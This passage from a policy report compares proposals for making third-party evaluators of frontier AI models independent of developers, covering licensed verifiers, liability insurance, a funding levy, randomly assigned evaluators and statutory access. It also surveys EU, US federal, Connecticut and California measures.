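To enforce all this, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. This body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether it reached the same conclusion, similar to the re-checks in Gujarat. To make the body hard to capture, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments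 could appoint and remove them.

These rules would remove most conflicts of interest that come from owning shares and some that come from future jobs and large clients, but developers would still choose their own auditors. The main drawback is that every ban shrinks a field that the paper estimates at a few hundred specialists. The proposal has wide support among evaluators, although the paper states that its many co-authors do not all endorse every claim.

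### Licensed private verifiers

A professional body can discipline its members, but it can't require developers to hire them. Several American proposals would give the government a role, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version. The government would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes.

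Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation. They argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas private verifiers would be closer to the technology and could revise their tests as it changed. According to MeriTalk, Fathom's Andrew Freedman has said that both American parties want "common sense guardrails" but that few people trust government alone to supply them.

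A licence makes a verifier answerable to the state as well as to its customer. If the verifier certified a model that then caused harm, the state could revoke its licence and put it out of business. METR and Apollo Research do not face that threat today.

AI Frontiers objects that the developer would typically still choose and pay the verifier. Suppose one licensed IVO wants three months to test a model and another says six weeks is enough. The developer has an obvious reason to hire the second, which gives the first a reason to work faster next year. Credit-rating agencies competed in much the same way for business from the companies they rated.

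Competition could make IVOs better or more lenient, depending on why developers want certificates. A developer trying to sell to hospitals might prefer a strict verifier, because hospitals would learn to ignore certificates from a lenient one. A developer that mainly wants protection in court needs only a valid certificate, so the more legal protection certificates bring, the less their credibility matters to developers.

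The model also requires expertise from the state. Officials who know too little to write good rules may also know too little to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Supporters can answer that judging outcomes is easier than designing tests. That is probably true for common harms such as fraud, where officials can count the cases, but with a rare catastrophe there may be no cases to count until it is too late to act.

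Licensing doesn't guarantee access either. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's access shapes its entire method, so a licensing law would have to say what verifiers are entitled to see. Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece, who both support the licensing model, helped write the January paper, which warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

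### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, which would compensate people harmed by their models. The proposal relies on an insurer's financial stake instead of a verifier's licence, since an insurer that misjudged a model's risk would have to pay the resulting claims.

The insurer would send its own auditors or hire some. The developer would still pay for them through its premium, but the auditors would be working for a company that loses money if they are too generous. The insurer would also have strong leverage when it asked for access. If OpenAI withholds a document, Apollo Research can only decline the work, whereas an insurer could refuse to cover the model, and OpenAI could not legally operate without cover.

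*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares AI insurance to car insurance, where insurers advise people on how to drive better and charge safe drivers less. An AI insurer could likewise lower the premium of a developer that met a safety standard. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer that covered several developers, or the businesses that use their models, would gain in the same way from a safeguard that protected them all.

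Insurers themselves seem less keen. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot set a sensible price because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim.

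The proposal is therefore somewhat circular, because insurers are supposed to bring about better verification but need verification before they can offer insurance. Insurance also does not always lead to better verification. CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never produced a good way to check customers' security. A legal requirement to insure might give insurers the verification they need by forcing developers to open their records to them. However, if no insurer would cover developers on any terms, the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier AI, and a government would probably either suspend the requirement or insure developers itself.

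The more serious problem is that some losses are too large for any insurer to cover. Suppose a developer is insured for up to $1 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year ($1 trillion ÷ 1,000), but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million, because it never pays more than $1 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would save the public far more than it cost, but the insurer would have no financial reason to ask for it. The developer's shareholders would have more reason to, since the claims could bankrupt the company.

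Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI systems, and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. METR and UK AISI exist mainly to study those uncertain risks.

Trout (2024) tries to solve this by making the government the insurer. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to the risk. He suggests basing the fee on "effective compute", which is the computing power used, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. The fee would give a developer a reason to be careful even about a disaster after which nobody could pay the claims. But there are no past disasters from which to calculate a price, so somebody would have to estimate the risk, and that person would need to be independent of the developers. A fee that depended only on computing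 power would avoid that argument each time, but would reward smaller training runs and not better safeguards. (By January 2026 Trout was working at the AI Underwriting Company, although his 2024 plan gives the main role to government.)

Insurance also does not encourage the publication of evaluation results. An insurer wants to know about a fault so that it can set the premium or demand a repair. But it may want to keep the fault private, because a published report that the developer knew of a danger would help people suing the developer, and the insurer would have to pay the damages.

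Mandatory insurance would greatly weaken an auditor's reason to please the developer, at least for ordinary losses. But insurers would still price catastrophic risk badly, the public would still be poorly informed, and premiums would burden smaller developers most.

### A levy, an assigned evaluator and a right of access

Other proposals would directly remove the developer's control over paying evaluators, choosing them and granting them access.

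Under a common levy, every frontier developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its sales. The fund would pay an evaluator $1 million to test the June model, whatever the evaluator found. The developer could no longer threaten to withhold the fee, and a nonprofit that now relies on donors could do more tests. If five developers each released four important models a year, the fund would need $20 million, which is about what Anthropic took in every five hours at its rate of sales in the first half of 2026.

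Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund of this kind and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money. The Forum could set up the fund quickly, but the Forum belongs to the developers. If it also chose who received the money, evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole instead of on individual companies, and a report that annoyed all the developers would be risky to write. A regulator or an independent board would be a better choice to run the fund.

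A levy would also do little if developers still chose their evaluators, because lenient evaluators would get more work. The Gujarat experiment changed both payment and selection, so it does not show whether changing payment alone would help.

With assignment, the developer would notify an outside body of the release. That body would remove any evaluator with a conflict of interest from its list of qualified evaluators, then choose one of the rest at random. The developer could object on stated grounds, such as poor security, but not because it disliked the evaluator's last report. Fees, free tokens and promises of promotion to a higher tier all put pressure on evaluators to please the developer. With assignment, the evaluator would know that its next job did not depend on doing so.

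If evaluators were chosen at random, the list of candidates would be short. If only three organisations could test the model's knowledge of biology, each would still be assigned to the same developer about a third of the time, and its staff would still make friends there. Random choice could also send a model that is mainly good at hacking to a team that mainly understands deception, unless the evaluator could bring in specialists. Developers could also fairly object that an evaluator who worked with all of them might pass their secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues mention this worry about shared auditors, and they call for independently selected audit teams only at their fourth level.

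Neither remedy would make the developer cooperate. The developer could still give the assigned evaluator an early, weaker version of the model, or answer its questions slowly until 1 June.

A government evaluator with statutory access would not need the developer's goodwill to do its job, though the work would still go better if the developer's engineers wanted to help. The evaluator would send the developer a notice demanding the final model, a version without safeguards, the relevant records and interviews with staff. If the developer provided these three weeks late, the evaluator could delay the release by three weeks. If the developer refused, a regulator could fine it or forbid it from selling the model.

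A House of Commons committee has called Britain's lack of such powers a gap in AI safety, while UK AISI says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Taxpayers would bear the cost, as would companies whose releases were delayed. A British law would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, and any such law would leave the evaluator dependent on its own government.

Combining the remedies could offset the weaknesses of each. A public body could use its legal power to obtain the June model, then give it to a private evaluator chosen at random and paid from the levy. The developer would not control access to the model, the choice of evaluator or the payment. If the law also gave the evaluator the right to publish after a fixed period, a minister would find it hard to suppress the result. No country has tried the whole combination for frontier AI, and it would take longer to set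 up than any of its parts.

### The law so far

The laws and agreements now in place are much weaker than that. Most concern how an evaluator behaves once the developer has chosen it.

| Measure | Status | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signing it helps a company to show that it obeys the AI Act | The developer | No common fund, so the developer or the evaluator's own backers | The European AI Office | The evaluator is qualified and outside the company |
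| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill, introduced in the House in July 2026 | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Federal overseers | The IVO has a licence |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law, enacted in spring 2026 | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The developer | A court may take account of the certificate | The state's consumer-protection department has approved the IVO |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Laws, signed in September 2026 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay, at market rates | No duty to publish findings; the state receives an annual report on the IVO's methods and funding | The developer does not control or manage the IVO, and pay does not depend on results |
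| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The European Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release, unless they cannot find any. This exception may matter while there are so few evaluators. Under the Code, developers are also expected to give outsiders "appropriate" access, but what that means in practice is not settled. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, but the AI Act still applies to the models they sell in Europe. Separately, the European Commission has the power to appoint its own experts. Of these systems, this comes closest to having a third party assign evaluators, but the power is meant for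 investigations, not for every release.

The American measures mostly follow the IVO model. The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, because it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut's pilot is optional, and its certificate would help a company in court without protecting it completely. AI Frontiers reports that Virginia has also told a state commission to study the model.

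California's SB 813 became law in 2026, although AI Frontiers states that it failed that year. According to the legislature's record, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the governor's signature in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a legal protection for developers. Under an early version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

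The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs and when to suspend them, for instance over conflicts of interest. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, but a developer that hires one may pay it, so AI Frontiers' main objection still applies. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help write the rules for their own verifiers.

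SB 813 bars an IVO from having any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but does not forbid financial dependence. The agency only has to consider whether an IVO stops its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An IVO that earned all its income from OpenAI might therefore qualify, unless the agency writes a stricter rule. AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

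The White House accord of September 2026 has the most powerful signatories but the fewest details. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and each company could satisfy it by hiring either an auditor as independent as METR is at Anthropic or a consultancy that also sells the company's products.

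Governments are such large customers that they could demand more of developers without waiting for new AI laws. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and specify how thorough it must be and who is qualified to do it. A health ministry could also choose the auditor itself. This would not affect developers that don't want government contracts, and an official in a hurry to buy a model might be tempted to choose a quick auditor, though the official would also be answerable if the model failed in a hospital.
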